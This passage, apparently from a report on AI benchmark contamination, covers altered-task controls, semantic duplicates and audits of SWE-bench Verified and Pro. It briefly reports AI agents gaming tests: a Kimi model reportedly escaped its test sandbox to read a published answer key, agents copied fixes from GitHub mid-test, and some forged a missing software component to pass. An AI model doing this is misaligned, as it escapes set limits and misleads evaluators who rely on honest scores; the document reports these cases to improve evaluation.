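Each model made four attempts at every original task and two at every altered one. If difficulty is spread evenly, as in the earlier examples, the margin of error on each fall in score is between 6 and 10 points, depending on how much of a task's difficulty carries over to its altered version. Both falls are therefore probably real, but they are too similar in size to show that one model depends more on familiar tasks.

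Qin and colleagues conclude that the models may overfit to particular benchmarks, but an altered task can also be harder than the original. Requiring lowercase file names adds an instruction that the agent can overlook, and changed starting code may conflict with the usual way of solving the problem. The alterations may also have introduced unclear wording or faulty tests. Each of these would lower the score of even a model that had never seen DeepSWE. Two models from different developers had similar drops in score, which a shared cause like these explains at least as well as contamination does.

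Ordinary inconsistency can look like memorisation too. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly, whether or not it has seen the question before. If it is given five close variants of one question and its answers are independent, it will get all five right only 86% of the time. A single failure on a variant of a question the model has just answered correctly is therefore poor evidence of memorisation. But such slips would not lower its average score on the variants, so they can't explain the falls on MaxxBench.

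### Controls for an altered test

One control is to run both versions on models released before the benchmark, since any fall in their scores comes from difficulty or from general trouble with the changes. DeepSWE is recent enough that strong models predate it, including GPT-5.5, which led its leaderboard at launch. If GPT-5.5 also fell by about 15 points on MaxxBench, contamination could account for little of the drop.

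Another control keeps the model fixed and adds new tasks. The evaluator commissions some tasks, alters them in the same ways as the familiar ones, and tests the model on both versions before publishing either:

excess fall = (original − altered, familiar tasks) − (original − altered, new tasks)

Suppose a model's score falls from 84% to 68% on the familiar tasks and from 80% to 68% on the new ones. Those are drops of 16 and 12 points, and only the 4-point difference between them can count as evidence of contamination or tuning. With 89 tasks in each group, that difference would have a margin of error of roughly 10 to 14 points, so a test the size of MaxxBench could detect only a large effect.

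Benchmark authors could make it easier to check for recall by writing two versions of every task before release and publishing one of each pair at random, so that neither version is an alteration of the other.

Evaluators can also learn from how an agent fails, without writing new tasks, by running the original tests on its solutions to the altered tasks. If a solution fails the new tests but passes the old ones, the agent has done the old task, as K3.1 Pro did when it followed grading rules that the edited files contradicted. Some of these failures will come from careless reading, particularly where the old requirement is also the more usual one, so evaluators should check whether the agent fails this way more often than a pre-release model does.

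Even a well-controlled test can miss contamination if what a model learned from the original question also helps it answer the altered version, as may have happened with the reworded LiveCodeBench problems.

### Near-copies that text matching misses

Like most developers' filters, the recall probe misses paraphrases. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training texts that pose benchmark problems in different words. They report the search in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, another version of their paper on semantic duplicates.

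The researchers used Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They converted 1% of its main training data and all of its fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes of text, into lists of numbers that represent meaning. For each benchmark item, they took the 100 training texts closest in meaning and had a language model judge whether any was a semantic duplicate. They checked 190 of these judgements by hand and found them generally sound.

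Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have one. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on long stories. They also found that one of Olmo's fine-tuning datasets contained exact copies of 70% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the developers had reported a score. The MBPP and Codeforces figures show how common near-copies are, but not how much they helped Olmo.

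To measure the help, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves. These are the gains on MBPP:

| Training material | Gain on the half it covered | Gain on the other half | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copies | 17 points | 2 points | 15 points |
| Semantic duplicates | 9 points | 7 points | 2 points |

The other half acts as a set of fresh equivalent items. When the model trains on exact copies, comparing the two halves reveals nearly all the inflation, but when it trains on semantic duplicates, the comparison reveals only 2 of the 9 points, because scores on the unseen items rise almost as much. A twin set or a hidden half would miss the same inflation. On MuSR the comparison revealed none of it, because scores rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the model trained on exact copies or on duplicates.

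Whether those gains count as inflation depends on what the score is meant to measure. The model improved on unseen MuSR problems but not on True Detective, a related benchmark, so the gain is little evidence of better reasoning in general. The effect also varies between benchmarks. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered the score. Part of the gain on the other benchmarks may come from the worked solutions in the training material, most of which were written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. But training on texts that merely resembled the test items produced little improvement, so the worked solutions are unlikely to explain the whole gain.

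The researchers also mixed a more realistic number of duplicates into other training data. Scores still rose on items the duplicates did not cover, by 13 to 19 points according to the paper's abstract and by 10 to 11 points for MuSR according to its introduction.

Spiesberger and colleagues argue that such near-copies accumulate as training sets grow, and training sets have grown at least 10,000-fold since 2020. When the copies arise independently of the benchmark, an increase in their number would raise public scores without widening the inflation gap.

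### Answers found during the test

Models can also look up answers during a test, which requires different checks from those for recall. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that a model reached the internet during a security test and read the solution from the benchmark's published answer key.

A recall probe can't detect look-up, because the answer was never in the training data. An altered task can, since the original answer will be wrong for the new version. Lower scores on altered tasks may therefore come from look-up even when the training data is clean, and evaluators need to run both versions under the same network rules.

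Cutting off the network removes the problem for most tests, but it is not an option for BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks agents to find obscure facts on the web. The evaluator has to rely instead on each run's log of the agent's searches and the pages it opened. The evaluator can count how many correct answers came after the agent had opened a page containing the test question, then block those pages and run the same questions again. The difference between the two scores estimates how much looking up the questions raised the score, provided each question is run enough times to average out luck in the search. The evaluator needs to update the list of blocked pages before each new round of tests because people keep copying and discussing the questions.

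## Separating contamination from faulty questions: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Recall checks and altered tasks both rely on the benchmark marking answers correctly. If it doesn't, a model can fail a task it has solved, or pass one it could hardly solve from the instructions alone. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro have both problems. Several groups have audited them closely enough to show how far an evaluator can separate faulty tasks from contamination.

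### How a bug fix becomes a task

On GitHub, programmers report a bug as an "issue" and submit a fix as a "pull request", which often includes tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns such fixes from 12 open-source Python projects into tasks. An agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change, called a patch. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the patch must pass every test in two hidden groups. Tests in the first group fail before the original fix and pass after it, so they check whether the patch fixes the bug. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the original fix, so they check whether the patch breaks anything else.

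The programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix, not to grade other people's. In one task from the scikit-learn project, the reported issue is that the `copy` setting has no effect, but the hidden test requires a warning whose exact wording the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers per task. It dropped the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault and drew SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks from the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. When OpenAI released the set in August 2024, it warned that models trained on web text had probably seen the tasks.

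### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026, progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

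- About 49 tasks had tests that were too narrow and required details the issue never mentions. In a task from the pylint project, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails.
- About 26 had tests that were too wide. In a task from the sympy project, the original fix dealt with three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the agent reads only one of them.
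- About 7 had other faults.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500.

OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the text for some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's ID alone. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check for that. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model recalled, so the result shows that the models had been exposed to some tasks, but not how much that raised their scores.

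Some of that exposure is older than the benchmark. In one Django task, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1, which was released in 2022. A model could have learned this from Django's release notes even if SWE-bench had never existed, so this exposure doesn't count as decay.

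### A ceiling of 83.6%, and scores above it

If no model can fairly pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest fair score is

(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 83.6%

The best score in February 2026 was 2.7 points below this line. With so little room left, scores will rise slowly even if models are improving quickly.

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 93.9%, or about 469 tasks. The model must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks, even if it solved all 418 others.

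A score above the line therefore shows that many of these tasks can be passed, but not how the model passed them. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), the agent may have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the surrounding code, or recalled it from training. Inference is plausible in a project with strict naming habits, and doing it well takes real skill. Recall is more likely when the detail is arbitrary. OpenAI suspected recall when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

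To check whether memorised patches explained Mythos Preview's lead, Anthropic estimated how likely each patch was to be memorised and recalculated the scores, using different thresholds to exclude suspect patches. According to *Section 6*, a set of notes on the system card, pass rates stayed stable and Mythos Preview came first at every threshold. This is fair evidence that copied patches don't account for the lead. But a check for copied code would probably miss an agent that remembered one function name and wrote the rest itself.

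Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for the missing details with and without access to the code. A model that can supply a detail only with the code is probably inferring it, while a model that can supply an arbitrary name without the code is probably recalling it.

### Faults that raise scores

The ceiling calculation counts only tests that are too strict, but tests can also be too lax and let wrong patches pass. *SWE-ABS*, by Yu, Cao and colleagues, introduced stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell to fifth.

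Aggarwal and Hu measured the opposite error. They had two language models compare each task's instructions with its tests and flag any task where a reasonable, correct patch could fail. On tasks that people had already labelled, the models flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones. Across SWE-bench Verified, they flagged 117 tasks (23%). The top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others. The leading agent had already scored above 76.6%, the highest score possible without passing any flagged tasks, so tasks flagged as overly strict aren't necessarily impossible.

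They then had a model loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed, which would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each agent's total. These gains are upper limits, because loosened tests also let some wrong patches through. When they had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed.

The two errors partly cancel out. Stricter grading would lower an agent's total by about 73 tasks on average, and fairer grading would raise it by a median of 45. The first figure may be too high, since the stronger tests could require details that the issue doesn't specify. An agent's total can therefore look about right even when the benchmark grades more than 100 of the agent's 500 patches incorrectly.

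### Evidence of familiarity with the tasks

Grading errors can't explain how a model finds its way around code it hasn't been shown. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet only the text of an issue and asked which files needed fixing. They did the same with BeetleBox, another set of bugs from popular projects, and with two editions of SWE-rebench, the live benchmark. These are the results for Claude 3.5:

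| Benchmark | Named every correct file from the issue alone | Named at least one from the issue alone | Named at least one when given a list of files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

The first column exaggerates the contrast if fixes in the other benchmarks involve more files, since the model then has more files to name. The second column avoids that problem, because a fix with more files gives the model more chances to name one, and the gap is still about 30 points or more. The last column shows that once the model could see the file names, it did about as well on SWE-rebench's January tasks as on SWE-bench Verified, so its advantage on SWE-bench Verified came mostly from already knowing the file names.

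Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the tasks probably leaked into training, but the model may simply know the projects. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as mostly simple bugs in a small set of well-known projects. A programmer who had worked on Django for years could also name the right file without looking, even if they had never seen the benchmark.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much scores depend on this familiarity. They disguised each project by rewording the issue, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the part near the bug, without changing what the program does. Across all 500 tasks, scores fell by 6.0 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 8.4 for GPT-5.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5.4-mini. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell by 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs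 of leakage. Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2. The models seem to rely more on knowing the project's code than on remembering the benchmark's text.

A disguise might also make a task harder even for models that had never seen it. As a control, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than the model, and it solved 19 with or without the disguise. This control is appropriate but weak, because it could have missed an effect as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified. An effect of that size in log-odds would have reduced the number of solved tasks by about six, which is within the margin of error of about eight.

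### What BenchChecker removes

*BenchChecker* filters out tasks whose fixes a model probably saw in training. It first gives the model fragments of a project's code and counts how often the model supplies a rare word that it couldn't infer from the context. If this happens often, the project was probably in the training data. It then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the training cutoff, since model developers usually train on recent copies.

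Every closed model tested seemed to have been trained on every project in the two benchmarks, so all the sorting happens in the second stage. Among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by between 5.2% and 11.8% of their original value. On the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark covering several programming languages, the largest fall was 55.9%.

Part of these falls reflects a harder mix of tasks, as with the top entry discussed earlier. For the SWE-bench Verified entry that fell most, reweighting by difficulty reduces the drop from 8.3 points to 5.3. Reweighting doesn't shrink the 55.9% fall on Multi-SWE-bench, but that figure depends on very few solved tasks. Llama 4 solved 20 of 128 tasks before filtering and 4 of 58 after. If it had solved 5 of the 58, the fall would have been 45%.

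All ten top SWE-bench Verified entries had a relative drop of at least 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours. *BenchChecker* interprets this as greater reliance on memory for harder bugs. That would fit the earlier finding that exposure helps most with questions a model can't work out, but only 42 tasks fall in this band. The leading entry solved 10 of the 17 that the filter removed and 9 of the 25 that it kept. The 23-point difference between these solve rates has a margin of error of about 30 points. The other nine entries add little evidence because they attempted the same tasks.

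The filter also doesn't choose tasks at random. A fix that survives unchanged for years may be simpler than one that programmers soon had to rewrite, so the remaining tasks could be harder even within a difficulty band. *BenchChecker* can't test this because it has no model that predates the fixes.

### SWE-bench Pro and its audit

When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Scale AI added written requirements to each issue so that agents would know what the tests check. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

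In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of these tasks were broken, and OpenAI retracted the recommendation it had made five months earlier. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI reviewed those twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true number could be higher.

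A score of 80.3% means 587 solved tasks, which is more than the number of sound ones by either count. Lax tests explain some of the excess, because they let incomplete patches pass:

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if models pass none of them | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Tasks whose main fault is lax tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Ceiling if models pass all of those | 76.7% | 75.4% |
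| Other broken tasks that a model scoring 80.3% must have passed | at least 26 | at least 36 |

The figure in the last row is between 15% and 20% of the remaining broken tasks. Guesswork and inference could explain a share that size, since agents passed 31% of the overly strict tasks on SWE-bench Verified.

Models may also be recalling solutions they have memorised. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 includes a note about evidence of memorisation with the model's SWE-bench Pro score. In a footnote for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says its own checks flagged some of the problems.

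Agents can also look up the fix during the test, and this may matter more than recall. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that one leading model had copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost tasks account for nearly 16 points on the full benchmark, so scores from runs with and without network access are not directly comparable.

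Even with the network restricted, results depend on the supporting software through which a model reads files and runs commands. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran every model with the same basic setup. GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3%, against the 54.4% OpenAI had reported, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, about 3 points more than Anthropic had reported. An auditor who compares one developer's old score with another's new one could easily mistake such a difference for contamination or progress.

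### The repaired version

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI published a repaired SWE-bench Pro in October 2026. They kept 642 of the 731 tasks, repaired 391 of those individually, and improved the shared grading software for all 642. Most of the individual repairs changed only grading files, for example to stop an unrelated test from failing a correct patch.

In the final round, two searches for faults flagged 200 tasks. In the first, a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and original fix. In the second, strong agents attempted every task, and a model judged whether the agent or a flaw in the task caused each failure. The second search found 39 faulty tasks that the first had missed. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flagged tasks, about two hours per task.

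The engineers' rule was that the instructions must state any behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how to program it. In one task, the tests expected an application called `Sample`, but agents who followed the instructions reported `Sample.app`, so the engineers revised the instructions to say that the `.app` ending should be removed. They never changed a test to match the instructions, and they generally discarded tasks that needed new tests. After each revision, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its fix, wrote a solution from the revised instructions. The revision went into the benchmark only if that solution passed.

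The new version also cuts agents off from the network and grades each patch on a clean copy of the project. The clean copy matters because some agents that couldn't download a software component had forged one, which passed on the agent's own machine but failed on the clean copy.

On the repaired tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and Claude Haiku 5.5 87.2%, so faulty tasks probably caused many of the earlier failures. But the rise from 80.3% to 99.4% doesn't show how many they caused, because the models, instructions, grading and selection of tasks all changed. Only running the same model on both versions under the same conditions would separate the effect of the repairs from that of the other changes.

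The repaired version can no longer rank the best models. Dan and colleagues also offer a subset of 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but they acknowledge that it doesn't separate the top four systems either. The repair also doesn't deal with memorisation, since the original fixes are older than the models. It even removes one sign that an agent remembers the tests, because the agent can't meet an unstated requirement once the instructions state them all. Maintainers should keep the faulty versions so that they can still check for this sign.

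### The auditors' interests

OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited, and it decided when to stop reporting them. It chose which 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks to audit based on its own model's failures. As Ganhotra notes, OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so outsiders can't check whether the verdicts favour its models. Scale AI has an interest in showing that SWE-bench Pro is still useful.

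OpenAI's main findings are more credible because it reported contamination in its own model as well as its rivals', and because it withdrew one benchmark that it had helped to create and another that it had recommended. Aggarwal and Hu also found faults on a similar scale. Their method flagged 35% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, close to the engineers' 34%. But the two sets of flagged tasks may differ, and a small difference in which tasks count can reorder models that are a point or two apart.

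### The order of checks

An auditor should deal with faulty tasks before measuring contamination, because faults can create a gap between old and fresh benchmark scores that looks like inflation. Suppose 16% of an old benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, and so are 30% of the tasks in a fresh set. A model that solves 90% of sound tasks would score about 76% on the old benchmark and 63% on the fresh one, a 13-point gap caused entirely by the difference in faulty tasks.

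The audits of the two benchmarks suggest this order:

1. Run all the models again under the same conditions, with the network closed and the project's later history removed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, notes a major upgrade to its supporting software in February 2026, so its scores from before and after that date aren't directly comparable.
2. Grade the original fix and an empty patch on every task. The fix should always pass and the empty patch should always fail.
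3. Have strong agents attempt every task, and examine successes as well as failures. Looking only at failures, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified, finds strict tests but misses lax ones.
4. Have engineers review the suspect tasks and a random sample of the others, without telling them which models passed. The random sample shows how many faults the earlier checks missed.
5. Recalculate every model's score on the sound tasks.
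6. Measure the inflation gap on the sound tasks, using fresh tasks that have been through the same review and older models to correct for difficulty.
7. Publish the verdict on each task, so that others can repeat the calculation.

### When to repair a benchmark and when to retire it

Repairing a benchmark makes sense if most of the faults lie in the instructions or the grading software, and if the sound tasks still separate the models that people want to compare. If the tests are wrong, writing new ones may cost nearly as much as building a new benchmark.

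SWE-bench Verified would have failed the second condition. Without the 82 faulty tasks, the model that scored 80.9% would have scored about 97% if it had passed none of them, or about 89% if it had passed 31, as GPT-5.2 may have done. Better grading would have made the scores more accurate but left little room for stronger models to score higher.

Saturation justifies retiring a benchmark only for the models that have saturated it. The repaired SWE-bench Pro can still distinguish between cheaper models, and a developer can use it to check that a new version of a product hasn't broken anything. When two models score near 97% on its 642 tasks, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the benchmark can't rank models whose scores are closer than that.

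When contamination is the problem, the maintainers need new tasks if the inflation gap on sound tasks varies between developers and is as large as the differences people use the benchmark to judge. Repairing the wording or grading will not help in that case. If the gap is similar for all models, it does less harm to the ranking, though the scores still overstate what each model can do.

Maintainers who repair a benchmark should give the repaired version a new number and run several older models on both versions. Otherwise, a reader who sees scores rise from 80% one summer to 99% that autumn can't tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from the repairs.

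## Turning measured gaps into a rate of decay

Fixing a benchmark's grading errors doesn't stop it from losing validity over time. To measure how fast this happens, an evaluator needs the inflation gap for the same benchmark at two or more ages, but the best-known studies measured it only once. To get a yearly rate from those studies, the evaluator has to divide the gap by the benchmark's age, which assumes that the gap started at zero and grew by the same amount every year.

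### Dividing each gap by its age

| Benchmark | Release | Age at test | Largest gap | Gap for leading models | Method | Largest gap ÷ age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | 2.6 years | 8 points | About 0 | Twin set | 3 points a year |
| TruthfulQA (part of one category) | September 2021 | Up to 2.3 years | 16 points | 11 points (GPT-4) | Twin set | 7 points a year |
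| AIME 2024 | February 2024 | About 1 year | 40 points for one model, 10 to 20 for many | 10 to 20 points | Next year's exam | 40 points a year for one model, 10 to 20 for many |
| LiveCodeBench problems | Up to 160 days before each model's cutoff | 0.2 years on average | 9.5 points | 9 to 9.5 points in 2024, none clear since | Before and after the cutoff | 43 points a year |

Zhang and colleagues queried the commercial models for their GSM8K study between 16 April and 10 July 2024, when the benchmark was about 2.6 years old. Dividing the 8-point gap by 2.6 years gives 3.1 points per year. The TruthfulQA twin set is valid only for models with a training cutoff before 1 January 2024, so the benchmark was at most 2.3 years old at the cutoff. Dividing the 16-point gap by 2.3 years gives 7.0 points per year. Balunovic and colleagues compared AIME exams a year apart, so their gap is already an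 annual rate.

The method can fail badly, as the last row shows. The older contest problems in Zhang and Stadie's comparison were on average only about 80 days old at the cutoff, so a 9.5-point gap works out at 43 points a year. At that rate, the gap would pass 80 points in two years. If the estimate is right, the inflation on those problems must have risen quickly and then levelled off.

The rate also depends on the date used to calculate the benchmark's age. The GSM8K row uses the day of the test, but a model stops learning at its training cutoff. Yi-6B-Chat, which had the 8-point gap, came out in November 2023, when GSM8K was about two years old. Using that date raises the rate to nearly 4 points a year, and using the model's training cutoff would raise it further.

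### Why these are worst cases

The last column uses the largest gap any model showed, and the largest of many noisy measurements is partly due to chance. If none of the 63 models in the GSM8K study had an inflated score, and chance affected each gap independently, the largest gap would still average about 4 points. Most of the 63 showed no significant drop.

The researchers also had reason to suspect the benchmarks they chose. GSM8K and AIME were among the tests developers quoted most, and Balunovic and colleagues found much smaller gaps on HMMT, a less prominent contest. Uncorrected differences in difficulty could account for several points of the TruthfulQA gap.

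Even so, the true inflation could be larger than these figures. Training on near-copies of a benchmark's items, or on its style, can raise scores on old and fresh items alike, so none of these methods would detect all of the resulting inflation.

The first three rows average about 8 points a year, taking 15 points for AIME, but this average is not a meaningful rate of decay. The rows cover small open models on school arithmetic, a few popular misconceptions, and 30 competition problems, so the average depends mainly on which benchmarks happened to have a fresh set. A point also means something different at 40% accuracy than at 90%.

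The rates also assume that the gap grows steadily. At 3 points a year, GSM8K's gap would be about 15 points five years after release, but if the 8 points came from an early jump, the gap would still be 8 points.

### Gradual decay or steps

A finished model does not change, so its gap stays the same if it is tested without network access. A benchmark's typical gap can grow only when developers release new models. The question is why some new models have large gaps and others have none.

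The gap may grow with the benchmark's age because copies of the items accumulate on the web and each new crawl picks up more of them. Models with similar training cutoffs should then have similar gaps. Alternatively, the gap may depend more on developers' decisions, such as which data they add in the later stages of training and which version they release. In that case, the gap would differ sharply between models with similar cutoffs, and some developers' models might never show one.

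Some evidence supports gradual accumulation. GPT-4 did better on programming problems that were mentioned more often on GitHub, and in the controlled training experiments described earlier, training on more copies of an item raised accuracy. But each 16-fold increase in copies added only about 20 points, so if copies accumulated at a steady rate, the gap would widen more slowly each year. If a benchmark gained 16 copies a year, the gap would reach 21 points in the first year and take another 15 years to reach 40.

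The evidence for steps is stronger:

- Models of similar date differ enormously. Four base models that Qin and colleagues probed in 2026 reproduced between 7% and 96% of HumanEval, which had been public for the same length of time for all their developers.
- Gaps have changed between versions of largely the same model. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden grading rules far more often than Kimi K3, which came out three months earlier. Two versions of DeepSeek-V3, also three months apart, differed by about 5 points in how far their scores on SWE-bench Verified exceeded their scores on fresh tasks.
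- The small PIT-4B models, whose training data stop at successive years, showed no extra gain on benchmarks just after release. If ordinary web text were enough to inflate scores quickly, these models should have shown it.
- Haimes and colleagues measured a gap of 13.1 points for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. The stated cutoff of GPT-3.5-Turbo was September 2021, the month TruthfulQA came out, so there was hardly any time for copies to accumulate in its main training data.

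The GPT-3.5 gap could come from later fine-tuning, from OpenAI's choice among versions, or partly from the new questions being harder. The first two are decisions a developer makes about a particular model.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because differences between developers at one date don't show how any developer's gap changed over time, and the comparisons between versions involve few tasks. The two accounts are also compatible, since the web determines how much material there is to learn from and developers determine how much of it a model sees. But steps fit the existing measurements better than a steady yearly increase does, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a new model's gap is its predecessor's plus a few points.

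### A half-life that allows for steps

A half-life can describe decay without assuming that any model's gap grows smoothly. Here it means the benchmark's age at which half of newly released models have an inflation gap above a stated size. An invented example, with a threshold of 5 points:

| Benchmark's age when the models came out | New models tested | Models with a gap above 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
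| Under 1 year | 12 | 2 (17%) |
| 1 to 2 years | 12 | 4 (33%) |
| 2 to 3 years | 12 | 7 (58%) |

If each year is represented by its midpoint, the share crosses 50% at an age of about 2.2 years. Unlike a half-life in physics, this one does not imply that half of what remains will decay in the next 2.2 years. A higher threshold gives a longer half-life, and if most developers keep a benchmark out of their training data, its share may never reach half.

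The calculation requires more data than any published study has collected:

- The benchmark's release date, and each model's training cutoff and release date. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, also ask auditors to record the time between a benchmark's release and a model's cutoff.
- Fresh equivalent items for every round of tests, with pre-release models to correct for difficulty.
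- Enough items that noise rarely pushes a gap over the threshold. With two 30-problem exams and a margin of error of 14 points, about one uninflated model in twelve would appear to have a gap above 10 points.
- Many models of each age. Seven out of 12 has a margin of error of about 28 points, and reducing that to 10 points takes nearly 100 models.
- A rule for which models count. Zhang and colleagues added several little-known models because they ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, and many of these did substantially worse on the fresh problems. Including more of them would shorten the half-life.

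Models from one developer often share training data, so a study should also report the result with each developer counted once. For strong models, the threshold should be in log-odds, because a model that scores 97% on the old items can hardly have a gap of 5 points. A threshold of 0.25 in log-odds corresponds to about 4 points at 80% accuracy and just over 1 point at 95%.

Existing results allow only rough bounds. In the GSM8K study, 17 of 63 models (27%) scored significantly lower on the fresh problems. For most models, a gap had to be about 3 to 4 points to be significant. By that standard, GSM8K had not reached its half-life after 2.6 years, although the models varied in age and were not a sample of new releases. AIME 2024 may have reached its half-life within a year, even with a 10-point threshold, since Balunovic and colleagues describe most leading models as contaminated. That estimate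 depends on the 2024 and 2025 exams being equally hard for models after adjusting for students' results.

### How fast benchmarks stop separating models

A benchmark can also become less useful because the best models' scores converge, whether or not those scores are inflated. To study this, Akhtar and colleagues collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text benchmarks that had good leaderboard data and generally appeared in at least five reports, then added some to fill gaps, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties and its top five scores.

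Their saturation index compares the spread of those five scores with the uncertainty:

index = exp[−(best score − fifth-best score)² ÷ (standard error of that difference)²]

The saturation index is 1 if the top five scores are identical and falls toward 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated at 0.7 or above, which means the best and fifth-best scores differ by less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 14 at 0.9 or above.

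The count depends on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To limit the influence of test size, they replace the number of items with its square root, so a 500-item benchmark is treated as if it had about 22 items. For the five benchmarks they describe in detail, the last column below shows the index recalculated with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Best minus fifth-best score | Published index | Index with all items counted |
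| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Under 0.01 |

Some extra caution may be warranted because leaderboards mix results from different test setups, which adds uncertainty beyond the choice of items. But not counting all items makes LiveCodeBench rank as highly saturated, even though the full count clearly separates its first and fifth models. With all items counted, fewer than 29 of the 60 benchmarks would qualify as highly saturated. MATH-500 would also no longer qualify, although its top five scores still differ by less than the usual margin of error.

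The index also does not account for how close the scores are to the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest value in the table, though its top score is about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation. Some of the 29 may therefore become useful again when better models arrive.

### Age and secrecy in the saturation study

Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle one and 0.60 for the oldest. Akhtar and colleagues say this trend is not statistically significant. If each group has about 20 benchmarks, the 11.6-point difference has a margin of error of about 30 points.

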